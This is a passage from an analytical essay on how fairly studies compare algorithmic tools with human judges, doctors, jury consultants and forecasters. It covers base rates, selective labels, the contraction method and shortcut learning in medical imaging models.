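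The biggest change came with violent crime, which had a base rate of only about 11%, compared with nearly half for reoffending of any kind. COMPAS was right about 89% of the time, people who got feedback about 83%, and people who got none only about 60%. People without feedback could not learn how rare violent crime was, and they predicted it far too often.

The tool was far more accurate than people here, but predicting that nobody would commit a violent crime would also have been right about 89% of the time. People's accuracy could have fallen to 60% even if they were just as good at telling defendants apart, because the base rate was lower. If half of all defendants reoffend, someone who flags 70% of those who will reoffend and 40% of those who won't is 65% accurate, about the same as COMPAS in the original study. At a base rate of 11%, someone who flags the same percentages of each group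 is 61% accurate. Telling participants the base rate at the start might have closed much of the gap.

Algorithms also beat people when both had a longer list of risk factors, including employment and drug use. This result is more worrying for human judgement because a real court file contains more than a few lines. The original experiment had removed most of the distractions that make people inconsistent.

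Judges see more than the participants in either study, but they don't learn within seconds whether they were right, and they never find out what a defendant they jailed would have done if released. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argued in *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009) that people develop reliable intuitions only where there are regular patterns to learn and they have a good chance to learn them. Weather forecasters can check a forecast the next day, but a parole board may wait years to find out how a decision turned out.

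People and a tool may also get unequal feedback in a study that gives them identical case files. American lawyers sometimes pay jury consultants to predict which jurors will favour their side. Murthy, Krishnamaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Juror Predisposition Using Machine Learning*, gave 410 mock jurors a questionnaire and then a summary of a wrongful-dismissal case. Three professional consultants read the questionnaires and predicted each juror's verdict. The consultants' majority vote was right for 69.3% of the 137 jurors left out of the models' training data. The best model, a random forest (which combines many decision trees), was right for 81.8%.

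Murthy and colleagues describe the two sides as having identical information, which is true of the questionnaires. But the model had also learned from 273 other jurors and their verdicts in the same case, whereas the consultants never saw a verdict. Holt's complaint applies here almost exactly. A fairer test would let the consultants study the same 273 questionnaires with the verdicts attached. They might not improve much, but the study didn't test this.

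The consultants did have some skill. The published figures imply that 78 of the 137 jurors gave the more common verdict, so always predicting that verdict would have been right 57% of the time.

### How the true answer is fixed

Whoever judges which predictions were correct can favour one side. In a 1941 study of electroshock treatment for schizophrenia, psychiatric staff predicted each patient's outcome before treatment, and staff judged the outcome at a meeting afterwards. Staff who remember predicting a recovery may be more inclined to see one, and Grove and Meehl suspect that this inflated the psychiatrists' score. The psychiatrists still did much worse than a scale of 30 weighted ratings. Among patients who recovered fully, the scale was right about 90% of the time and the psychiatrists about 52%. Any such bias would have favoured the psychiatrists, which makes the evidence for the scale's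 advantage stronger.

With criminal records the bias may go the other way. Courts care about crimes, but researchers can count only the ones that come to official notice, usually through an arrest. A tool fitted to arrest data predicts arrests, which depend partly on where the police patrol. A person who correctly judges that someone will commit a crime is counted as wrong if the police never find out.

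Medical studies often treat the diagnosis in the patient's file as the correct answer, though it can be wrong. A prediction can also be partly right. If a doctor answers "pneumonia" and the file names the bacterium that caused it, a grader has to decide whether the answer is close enough. Graders should at least not know whether a person or a machine gave the answer.

### OpenAI's o1 on 76 emergency patients

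In April 2026, researchers from Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center published a study in *Science* comparing physicians with o1, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) gives the example of a patient who had a blood clot in the lungs and began to get worse. The medical team suspected that the medicine wasn't working. The model identified signs of a history of lupus in the patient's records and correctly suggested that heart inflammation was the cause.

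In the part of the study that drew most attention, o1 and two physicians read the records of 76 real emergency patients. At triage, when staff knew least about each patient, o1 gave the right diagnosis or a very close one in 67.1% of cases, compared with 55.3% and 50.0% for the physicians. *Science*'s own news report, which Human Progress' *AI is starting to beat doctors at making correct diagnoses* reprints in part, concluded that the model "often outperformed physicians".

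o1 was right for about 51 patients, one physician for about 42 and the other for about 38. The 95% confidence intervals, which express the uncertainty from a limited sample, run from about 56% to 77% for o1's accuracy and from about 44% to 66% for the better physician's.

The overlap doesn't rule out a real difference between o1 and the physicians. They all diagnosed the same patients, so each comparison depends on the patients whom only o1 or only the physician got right. o1 got nine more patients right than the better physician. If it was right on 12 patients whom the physician got wrong, and wrong on three whom the physician got right, the 95% interval for its lead runs from about 2 to 21 percentage points. If their successes were unrelated, they would have differed on about 37 patients, and the interval would run from about −4 to 27. Even then, the interval for o1's 17-point lead over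 the other physician would narrowly exclude zero.

The jury study found a lead of almost the same size, about 12 points, on 137 cases, with a paired interval from 5.8 to 19.7. The emergency study would have needed about 130 patients to rule out a tie with the better physician in the less favourable scenario, and about 700 to measure the lead to within five points.

The study also had too few physicians, which more patients would not have fixed. There were only two, and their scores differed by five points. Both were specialists in internal medicine, and neither worked in emergency medicine. An emergency doctor's first task at triage is to find out whether the patient has something that could kill them in the next few hours, not to name the final diagnosis. A doctor who does that task well may score badly on this test.

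The model and the physicians all worked from text alone. That made the comparison fair, but a doctor at the bedside can also see that a patient is grey and struggling to breathe, which is the kind of information that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call U. Two other physicians graded the answers without knowing which came from the model. The model's lead was largest when the least information was available. Once the patients were being admitted and their records were fuller, o1 was right about 82% of the time and the physicians 70% to 79%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

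On this evidence, o1 was probably at least as good as these two doctors at naming a diagnosis from a sparse written record. Newer models are much stronger than o1, so a current language model would probably do better on the same task than o1 did in the study.

### Microsoft's MAI-DxO

Real doctors ask questions, order tests and change their minds as they go, instead of starting with a complete file. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tries to imitate this process with 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case begins with two or three sentences about a patient, for example a 52-year-old man in Argentina with a fever and failing lungs. The person or machine being tested can then ask about the patient, order specific tests or commit to a diagnosis.

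A language model called the Gatekeeper holds the complete file, including the answer, and releases only what the contestant asks for. Many questions concern tests that nobody performed on the real patient. At first the Gatekeeper replied that such results weren't available, but this revealed which questions were unlikely to lead to the diagnosis, so the researchers had it generate plausible results instead. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies and flagged eight as potentially problematic, but none of the eight revealed the diagnosis. Another model grades the final answer on a five-point scale, and a four or five counts as correct. Microsoft's own physicians regraded 112 diagnoses and disagreed with that model on only five.

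The invented test results are still a concern. A model with access to the answer writes them to fit the case, whereas real tests are sometimes misleading. A contestant who orders many tests may therefore learn more from them in the simulation than in a hospital.

Microsoft's MAI-DxO has one language model play five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of possible diseases, the second picks tests, the third argues against the leading diagnosis, the fourth watches costs and the fifth checks for mistakes. A peer-reviewed version of the work appeared in *Science* in October 2026, with a second set of 325 emergency cases. eWeek's *The Rise of the AI Doctor* describes the conditions the physicians worked under in the 2025 version, and IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* gives the later results.

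| Test | MAI-DxO | Physicians | What the physicians could use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal cases, 2025 | 85.5% | 19.9% | No reference works, digital tools or colleagues |
| Journal cases, 2026 | 83.2% | 36.1% | Reference works, no colleagues |
| Emergency cases, 2026 | 80.3% | 46.8% | Reference works, no colleagues |

In 2025 Microsoft announced that its system was four times as accurate as doctors. The 21 doctors had a median of 12 years' experience, but they could not look anything up, as doctors normally would when faced with a baffling illness. Physicians in the 2026 version could use reference works and scored almost twice as high, though other differences between the two tests may explain some of the increase.

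The doctors were still far behind, and with more than 300 cases in each set, the gaps are far too large to be luck. But they were generalists working alone. UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* points out that specialists or whole teams normally handle such cases, and the study included neither. A family doctor with a patient like the man in Argentina should often refer him to somebody else, but a referral earns no credit in the simulation.

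The journal cases also all have an answer, usually an interesting one. This test would hardly penalise a doctor who suspected a rare disease in every patient with a headache, though that habit would do a great deal of harm in an ordinary clinic. The emergency cases are more ordinary, but Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026) explains that they cover only admitted patients with a clear complaint and a final diagnosis, and exclude anyone who went straight to intensive care.

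Clinicians who reviewed 71 of the emergency cases corrected the reference diagnosis in 13 of them, or 18%. If the unreviewed cases had errors at the same rate, a perfect diagnostician would score about 82% against the uncorrected answers. Some of the corrections may have been too small to affect the grading, which would raise that figure. Even so, a score in the eighties could partly reflect an ability to predict what the hospital recorded, including its mistakes.

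Most of the lead over the physicians comes from the underlying language model. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 78.9% on the journal cases with a short, plain prompt, and Microsoft's panel of imaginary doctors added only about four points, although it also cut the estimated cost of tests. With the newer GPT-5.5, according to Inc. Russia, the panel raised accuracy from 72% to almost 87% on the journal cases but made no difference on the emergency cases, where the model scored about 85% with or without it.

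The models may have memorised the answers, because the journal published the cases between 2017 and 2025 and a model released in 2026 may well have been trained on them. The 2025 researchers guarded against this by holding back the 56 most recent cases. The models did about as well on the emergency cases, which are better evidence because only approved researchers can obtain those hospital records.

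None of these tests involved living patients. Microsoft and Beth Israel Deaconess plan a study in which consenting patients will talk to MAI-DxO while receiving their usual care, and the researchers will compare its recommendations with the doctors' decisions.

### Forecasts of future events

Forecasting contests avoid two of these problems, because nobody can memorise an answer that doesn't exist yet, and the outcome usually shows who was right. Researchers can also choose very strong human opponents. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares language models with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments. It scores both with a version of the Brier score that adjusts for question difficulty.

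In October 2025 the superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model in the comparison, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 (lower is better). Models were already more accurate than the general public. The institute extended the trend in a straight line and estimated that models would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. Several generations of stronger models have appeared since GPT-4.5, so the gap of 0.02 is out of date for the best current systems.

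Metaculus, a forecasting website, held four quarterly contests from mid-2024 to mid-2025. Its team of professional forecasters beat the best group of bots every time, and by more in the last contest than in the first. The bots improved over the year, but the professionals may have too, and the questions changed each quarter. The contests also predate the current models.

The information each forecaster gets matters as much here as in medicine. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price works as a forecast. When the organisers showed GPT-4.5 the market's figure, it gave almost the same number. Staying close to the market price is a sensible way to forecast, but the resulting score largely reflects the judgement of the people who placed the bets.

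The number of questions can also be misleading. Fifty questions about inflation, interest rates and share prices in the same month may all depend on one piece of economic news, so a forecaster who happens to guess that news correctly will look good on all fifty.

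## Comparing a tool with decisions already made in court

Judges make jail-or-release decisions millions of times a year, but court records lack some of the information needed to compare those decisions with a tool's. A researcher could run the tool on the recorded facts about past defendants, see whom it would have released, and compare the results with the judges' decisions. This seems better than any experiment because real judges saw the defendants in person and made decisions that mattered. However, the records don't show how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. They also leave out things the judge saw, and they contain the judge's decision but not the prediction behind it.

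### Outcomes that nobody observed

When a judge jails a defendant before trial, nobody finds out whether that person would have come to court. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) formally analyzed this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem*. The "label" is the outcome, which is known only for cases selected by an earlier human decision. Lenders have the same problem because they never learn whether an applicant they turned down would have repaid the loan.

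In many courts the judge decides who goes to jail only indirectly, by setting bail. Defendants who can't raise the money may stay in jail. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that past bail decisions therefore hide the outcomes that risk tools are meant to predict. An outcome may be missing more because the defendant was poor than because the judge feared releasing them. Defendants who do pay have a financial reason to come back, so their behaviour is an imperfect guide to what people would do if released without bail.

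An obvious way to fill in each missing outcome is to use the outcomes of released defendants with the same recorded facts. Suppose a court has 200 defendants and writes down only whether each has a short or long criminal record. The judge also notices whether a relative has come to court and promised to bring the defendant back, but nobody writes this down.

| Criminal record | Judge's decision | People | Would really miss the hearing if free | Filled in from released people with the same record |
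|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | released | 50 | 5 | 5 |
| Short | jailed | 50 | 30 | 5 |
| Long | released | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| Long | jailed | 50 | 30 | 10 |

The judge releases 100 people, and 15 miss their hearings. A tool fitted to the released people gives a 10% risk to anyone with a short record and 20% to anyone with a long one. If it may also release 100 people, it releases everyone with a short record. According to the filled-in outcomes, only 10 of them would miss their hearings, so the tool seems to cut missed hearings by a third. In fact 35 would miss them, more than twice as many as under the judge. The estimate is wrong because the tool would release 50 people whom the judge had good reason to jail, and filling in their outcomes treats them as if they would behave like people with a relative waiting for them.

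If the relatives made no difference, jailed and released people with the same record would behave alike, so the repair would be right and the tool's advantage would be real. But the court's file would look the same either way. From the file alone, anywhere from none to all of the 50 jailed people with short records might have missed their hearings if released, so the tool's total could be anything from 5 to 55.

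Researchers can get a single figure only by making assumptions about how judges chose whom to release. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) assumes that release was unrelated to the outcome among people with the same recorded facts, and that every kind of defendant had some chance of release. When judges also act on unrecorded information, the paper derives only a range.

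Researchers can test how wrong the first assumption would have to be to change the conclusion. *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) adds to the model a hypothetical unrecorded fact that affects both the judge's decision and the defendant's behaviour. In the invented court, the tool's lead disappears once we assume that jailed people with short records would have been twice as likely to miss a hearing as released people with short records. Anyone who knows the court can then consider whether a factor of two is plausible.

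The second assumption can fail too, since the law may bar some defendants from bail. For people whom every judge would jail, *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes treating the judges' agreement as evidence and recording the outcome they evidently expected. This makes sense if judges are usually right when they all agree, but it cannot reveal a mistake they all make.

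Some researchers assume that jailed people would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score, while acknowledging that this may be wrong. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe how Stevenson and Doleac used this assumption to simulate what would have happened if judges in Virginia had always followed a sentencing tool introduced in 2003. The simulation produced shorter sentences and less imprisonment, with slightly more reoffending. The true increase in reoffending would be larger if the judges had jailed some people because of danger signs that nobody recorded.

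### Decisions with other aims

Even a complete set of outcomes would not show what the judges had predicted. A judge who sends a low-risk man to prison for a serious crime may know he is unlikely to reoffend but want to punish him or deter others. Counting that sentence as a bad prediction would be a mistake. Economists call this the omitted payoff problem.

Bail decisions are a better test of a tool than sentencing decisions because the law allows judges fewer aims. *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) says that judges there base bail decisions on the risk that the defendant will fail to appear in court. But judges can still disagree about how high that risk must be to justify jailing someone. Two judges with identical predictions might release 60% and 90% of their defendants. The stricter judge would have fewer missed hearings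 without predicting them any better, so a fair comparison has to compare the tool and the judges at the same release rate.

### Starting from the lenient judges

Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a method called *contraction*, which avoids filling in missing outcomes. It depends on courts assigning cases to judges more or less at random, so that strict and lenient judges see defendants who are similar even in ways that nobody records.

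Suppose each judge gets 1,000 defendants, none of whom the developers used to fit the tool.

1. Take the people whom the lenient judge released. She released 900, and 180 of them missed their hearings.
2. Rank those 900 by the tool's predicted risk.
3. Jail the riskiest, on paper, until as many people remain free as under the strict judge. He released 700, so the tool jails 200 more. Of those 200, 80 had missed their hearings.
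4. Compare the two groups of 700. In the tool's group 100 people missed their hearings, and in the strict judge's group 119 did.

The tool can release only people whom the lenient judge released, so every outcome in this comparison really happened, and the tool can't make the error in the table above. The strict judge in the example did better than chance but worse than the tool. Jailing 200 of the 900 at random would have prevented about 40 missed hearings, his extra strictness prevented 61, and the tool's choices would have prevented 80.

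*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls contraction a "heuristic" and offers a more formal method that uses the same differences between judges. One weakness of contraction is that it compares a lenient judge assisted by a tool with a strict judge working alone. In the example, the lenient judge has already jailed 100 people, using whatever she noticed in court.

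Suppose that 250 of every 1,000 defendants would miss their hearings if all were released. The lenient judge's 100 jailed defendants must then include 70 of them. If she is unusually perceptive, a typical judge who jailed 100 people might have caught only 51, leaving 199 among the 900 released. If the tool again caught 80, 119 released defendants would miss their hearings, the same number as under the strict judge. The tool's result under contraction therefore includes any special skill the lenient judges have.

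### The New York simulation

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) applied this approach to bail decisions in New York City. The tool used gradient-boosted trees, a method that builds many small decision trees in sequence, each built to correct the errors of the ones before.

In the study, strict judges jailed additional people from the whole range of predicted risk, rather than just the next-riskiest people after those whom lenient judges jailed. This left a lot of room for improvement. Judges were most likely to release high-risk people when the current charge was minor, and they tended to treat low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious. A model fitted to imitate the judges' decisions did better than the judges, as Lewis Goldberg's formulas had done with psychiatric diagnoses.

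Contraction can only test what happens when a tool jails more people. A city that used the tool for every case would also release some people whom even the lenient judges jail, and nobody knows how they would behave. Kleinberg and colleagues ran the simulation for these defendants under several assumptions about how much the unrecorded information mattered.

The researchers estimated that the tool could reduce crime by up to 24.7% with the same share of defendants in jail, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% with no more crime. A city could not achieve both in full. "Crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court, so the 24.7% figure is not an estimate of the fall in offences such as robbery. In the simulation, the tool could achieve these gains while also reducing racial disparities. The gains remained when the researchers allowed for judges who might deliberately avoid jailing people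 with jobs or spouses.

The estimates assume that cases are assigned to judges almost at random, that judges care only about the risks the law lets them consider, and that lenient judges are no better than strict ones at using what they see in court. They also depend partly on guesses about the people whom every judge would jail. Finally, they assume that courts would always follow the tool, which real courts don't do. I wouldn't call any of these assumptions absurd, but together they make the headline figures estimates of what might be possible, not measured results.

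### Mistakes that no preference can explain

In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (2024), economist Ashesh Rambachan reanalyzed the New York data with weaker assumptions. Kleinberg and colleagues had pooled the judges, so in Rambachan's view their conclusions hold only if all judges have the same private information and weigh jail against missed hearings in the same way. He tested each judge separately and let judges differ in both respects.

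No pattern of decisions can prove a mistake if every recorded fact might affect how much a judge minds jailing someone, or if jailed defendants might have behaved in any way at all if released. Rambachan therefore assumed that certain facts, such as earlier missed hearings, matter to judges only as evidence of risk. He used the near-random assignment of cases to judges to set a limit on how badly the jailed defendants could have behaved.

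Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each get 100 defendants with short criminal records, and the two groups are comparable. The lenient judge releases 90, and 18 miss their hearings. Even if all ten people she jailed would have missed theirs, the total would be 28. The strict judge releases 60, and 12 miss their hearings. Because the groups are comparable, his total would also have been at most 28 if he had released everyone, so at most 16 of the 40 he jailed, or 40%, would have missed their hearings.

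Now suppose that half of the people with long records whom the judge releases miss their hearings. He could jail some of them, release the same number of people with short records, and expect fewer missed hearings with no more people in jail. No matter how much he dislikes jailing people or what he noticed in court, his decisions don't make sense if his predictions are accurate.

At least 20% of the New York judges failed tests of this kind. The share who predict badly may be higher, because a judge can do so and still pass. The mistakes were concentrated among defendants whose records suggested very low or very high risk, and the judges reacted too little to the difference between the two groups.

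Replacing the judges' decisions only where they made these mistakes was at least as good as leaving them alone. Rambachan's 2022 version of the paper estimates the size of the effect, using a weighted average of the rates of missed hearings and jailing. Under the least favourable assumption the data allowed about how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, this limited replacement improved the result by up to 20%. Letting the tool make all the decisions could make the result up to 25% worse, depending on the weights. That figure is a worst case, not a forecast, but it means the data don't establish that full replacement would help. One possible reason is that, in the middle of the risk range, the recorded facts predict little and a judge's own observations are more useful.

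### Judges who override a tool

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) suggests that the value of those observations varies greatly between judges. The study covers a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States where judges receive a risk assessment and a recommendation, which they often override. For each judge, it compares the rate of misconduct (missing court or being arrested again) with the rate the tool would have produced by releasing the same share of defendants.

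To calculate the tool's rate, the researchers needed to estimate how everyone below a given risk score would behave if released, including people whom the judges jailed. They did this using differences between judges. Suppose that judges who release 80% of these low-score defendants see misconduct by 12% of those released, and judges who release 90% see 13%. Extending the line to full release gives 14%. This is a guess about people whose behavior after release was never observed, but the results were similar when the researchers extended the trend in other ways, or stopped at the most lenient judge's release rate and calculated a range for everyone else.

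On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the tool when they overrode it, and nearly 70% would have done at least as well by choosing their overrides at random. The other 10% beat the tool. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the sample had 62 judges, so this group is only about six people. That is too few to be a comfortable basis for policy, although the calculation allowed for luck in each judge's results.

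The better and weaker judges overrode the tool about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, but they differed in how they used information the tool lacked. The better judges outperformed a model that imitated their decisions from the recorded facts, so their departures from the model must have contained useful information. Goldberg's judges had not outperformed their model. The weaker judges did worse than the model that imitated them. They gave too much weight to an out-of-state address and too little to aggravating factors. After hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial, they also jailed more low-risk people, without detectably reducing misconduct.

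A court would find it hard to identify the better judges by their credentials. These judges had about as much experience as the others and similar politics, though fewer had worked in law enforcement. They were also spread evenly from lenient to strict. Contraction would make a tool look better than it is if the lenient judges were the more perceptive ones, so this even spread is mildly reassuring, though New York's judges may be different.

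These judges had all seen the tool's advice before they decided, so the study compares the tool alone with judges who could override it. The judges in the New York studies worked without the simulated tool.

### A tool that did worse than the judges

By contrast, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) made more errors than judges did on their own. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, judges in that setting could release a defendant on a signature alone or require a small or large cash bail. The PSA's extra false positives were therefore people for whom it recommended cash bail but who would not have reoffended.

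This contradicts the New York result less directly than it seems to. The PSA is a simple points table, while Kleinberg and colleagues fitted a much more flexible model to local data, so a failure of one is weak evidence about the other. The comparison also tests something different, because a recommendation depends on the cut-off as well as the ranking of defendants.

Suppose 30 of 100 defendants would reoffend. The judge requires cash bail from 20 people, 10 of whom would reoffend, and so makes 30 errors: 10 false positives and 20 false negatives. A tool recommends cash bail for 50 people, 20 of whom would reoffend, and so makes 40 errors. If 12 of the 20 people it ranks as riskiest would reoffend, then using it to choose only those 20 would produce 26 errors, fewer than the judge made. The tool's higher error count would then be due to its cut-off, which officials could change quickly.

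At the harsher cut-off, the tool has 20 more false positives than the judge but 10 fewer false negatives. Someone might still prefer it if they think failing to flag a future offender is more than twice as bad as demanding cash from someone harmless. Rambachan's ambiguous result for full replacement depends on the same kind of weighting, and more court data would not settle it.

More data could settle some of the remaining questions. Researchers could run a flexible model and the PSA on the same defendants, with both set to the judges' release rate, to find out how much of the conflict comes from the tools and how much from the cut-offs. The value of unrecorded information is harder to measure. The best evidence would come from randomly releasing some defendants whom judges would normally jail, but few courts are likely to agree to that.

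## Why learned tools make errors that people would not

The judges who did worse than the tool in the mid-Atlantic study made familiar mistakes that a colleague could have warned them about, such as jailing more low-risk people after hearing about a violent crime. Learned tools also make mistakes that people would not expect, because fitting keeps whatever patterns predict the recorded answers, and many of those patterns have nothing to do with the reasons a person would give. This can go wrong in several ways, and more than one can affect the same tool.

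### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but has no stable link to what the developers want the tool to detect. Suppose two hospitals each supply chest X-rays of 1,000 patients, and each puts its own mark in the corner of its images. At the first hospital 40% of the patients have the disease, and at the second 5% do. A model uses only the mark, and gives everyone from the first hospital the higher risk score. Comparing the scores of each sick patient with those of each healthy one gives these results.

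| Sick patient from | Healthy patient from | Pairs | Model's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hospital | Second hospital | 400 × 950 = 380,000 | right |
| First hospital | First hospital | 400 × 600 = 240,000 | tie |
| Second hospital | Second hospital | 50 × 950 = 47,500 | tie |
| Second hospital | First hospital | 50 × 600 = 30,000 | wrong |

Counting each tie as half right gives an AUC of 523,750/697,500, or 0.75. That is higher than the AUC of any of the six pretrial court tools, even though the model uses no information about lungs. Within either hospital, every pair is a tie, so the model's AUC there is 0.5, the same as chance.

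In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues found nearly the same situation in real data. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of those from Mount Sinai in New York and 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), so ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A neural network trained on images from both places reached 0.931 on new images from both. Its AUC was only 0.805 within Mount Sinai, 0.733 within the NIH and 0.815 at a third system in Indiana.

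The network did about as well in Indiana as it did within Mount Sinai, although Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the estimate is rough. The 0.931 figure is misleading because it partly reflects the network's ability to tell the two hospitals apart.

To check this explanation, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. When 5% of the images from each hospital showed pneumonia, the network's AUC was 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the shares were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new images from the same two hospitals and fell to 0.641 on images from Indiana. The shortcut improved the score that a developer would normally report but made the tool worse in Indiana.

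Removing the hospital's mark would not have solved the problem. A separate network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. The metal tokens that technicians place beside the patient helped it do so, but most small regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital. Another network told Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency ones without error. The researchers learned only afterwards that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers and that the emergency images were stored with their colours inverted.

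Detectors of COVID-19 in X-rays are a more extreme case. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) describes a detector built the way other teams had built theirs, with X-rays of infected patients from one source and X-rays of uninfected patients from another. Any difference between the sources therefore also distinguished infected from uninfected patients. The detector had an AUC of 0.992 on new images from the same sources and 0.76 on images from other hospitals, so it lost about half of its advantage over chance.

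X-rays carry a small marker showing left or right, and its style differed between the sources. DeGrave and colleagues then replaced the marker on one infected patient's X-ray with one from an uninfected patient's X-ray. The model's odds of COVID-19 fell from about 22,000 to 1 to about 80 to 1. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. The model still gave the right answer for this patient, but no radiologist would have changed the odds at all because of the marker. DeGrave told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that clinical use of such models was probably "rare or nonexistent", partly because doctors usually diagnose the disease with a laboratory test.

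Testing a tool at a new hospital reveals a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working there. Doctors everywhere treat a collapsed lung by putting a drain in the chest, so a model that relies on drains may do well at every hospital. But it would miss untreated patients, who have no drain yet and most need a diagnosis. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) found that models did worse on two public collections of X-rays once the images with drains were left out. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites a test of six newer models that learn from images and text together, all of which did better on X-rays with drains than on those without.

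Images of microscope slides also carry traces of the hospital they came from, because laboratories stain tissue differently and use different scanners. Many tools for reading slides now start from a *foundation model*, a large network that developers train on huge numbers of images and others then adapt to particular tasks. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) tested ten of these models. For each image, the researchers took the 50 others that the model represented as most similar, and counted how many showed the same type of cancer and how many came from the same medical centre. For nine of the ten models, more of the similar images shared the medical centre than the cancer type. A classifier built on one of them, Phikon-v2, identified the cancer type correctly 83% of the time and the centre 99.3% of the time.

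Later work has reduced this weakness but not removed it. Yajnik, Asif and Minhas found in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (2026) that foundation models for pathology cope better with altered images and unfamiliar data than older networks do, but that making them larger brings diminishing returns. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that Kömen and colleagues analyzed 20 such models and found none fully robust, even after correcting both the images and the models' representations of them.

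Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) report the most encouraging result in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*. They trained ten models further to ignore differences in scanners and stains. The average rose from 0.72 to 0.87 on an index where 1 means fully robust, and the models also did better on most medical tasks. Phikon-v2 had grouped slides from five Dutch centres by centre, but after the extra training it grouped them by whether they showed cancer, although none of those centres had contributed to the training. The researchers work for Waiv, which developed the method, so an independent test would be valuable.

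Progress in radiology has been less obvious. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2025 review, looked at six recent models that researchers had tested both where they were developed and at other sites. All six did somewhat worse at the other sites.

### Past treatment hidden in the data

In the 1990s, American researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could treat the low-risk ones at home. A neural network did best, with an AUC of 0.86 compared with 0.77 for a regression, but the team decided not to use it on patients. According to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015), this was because another of the models, which produced readable rules, had learned a rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying.

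Pneumonia patients with asthma really did fare better than the average patient, because hospitals knew that pneumonia was dangerous for them and often sent them straight to intensive care. A tool that used this pattern to send them home would have denied them the care that kept them alive. The team feared that the neural network had learned the same pattern, along with others that nobody had noticed.

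More testing on the same kind of records would not have revealed the danger. Asthmatics died less often in those records, so a model that rated them low-risk scored better than one that didn't.

In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) write X for the recorded facts, T for whether a person received the intervention (1 if so, 0 if not), Y for the recorded outcome and Y(0) for the outcome the person would have had without the intervention. A doctor deciding whether to send someone home needs E[Y(0) | X], the expected outcome without intensive care. A tool fitted to every record instead estimates E[Y | X], the expected outcome under whatever care past doctors chose.

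Suppose a hospital treated 100 pneumonia patients with asthma. It sent 80 to intensive care, where 4 died, and kept 20 on an ordinary ward, where 4 died. Of its other pneumonia patients, all on ordinary wards, 12% died. A tool fitted to every record would put the asthmatics' risk of death at 8%, below the other patients' 12%, but a tool fitted only to patients on ordinary wards would put it at 20%.

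This is the selective-labels problem again, in a hospital instead of a court. Like released defendants, the 20 untreated asthmatics can represent the whole group of 100 if nothing unrecorded affected both the choice of ward and the outcome. Then E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y | X, T = 0]. But doctors probably kept the milder cases on the ward, so even 20% may be too low an estimate for all 100.

Caruana and colleagues tried a different remedy, a model that adds up a separate contribution from each fact or pair of facts. Doctors can inspect each contribution as a graph. The model was about as accurate as the best opaque methods they tried. It contained the asthma pattern and similar patterns for chest pain and heart disease, all of which an expert could edit out. This approach works well with a few dozen named facts, but less well with an X-ray, which has tens of thousands of pixels.

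Analysts now often ask language models to write the code for a predictive tool, and the models tend to repeat the mistake. Zhang and Coston asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write such code for child welfare, health care and employment. Without a hint, the six models they tested in August 2026 never used a suitable method for child welfare or health care. Five newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, used a suitable method in 23% of the child-welfare responses and 2% of the health-care responses. In 57% of the child-welfare responses, the newer models mentioned the problem in their explanation but did not deal with it in the code.

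The newer models chose a suitable method more than 99% of the time when the prompt explained in plain language how the intervention affected outcomes and when staff would use the predictions. The older models did so about half the time when the prompt didn't name the target. However, the analysts who most need help probably won't know to include this explanation.

### A proxy in place of the real target

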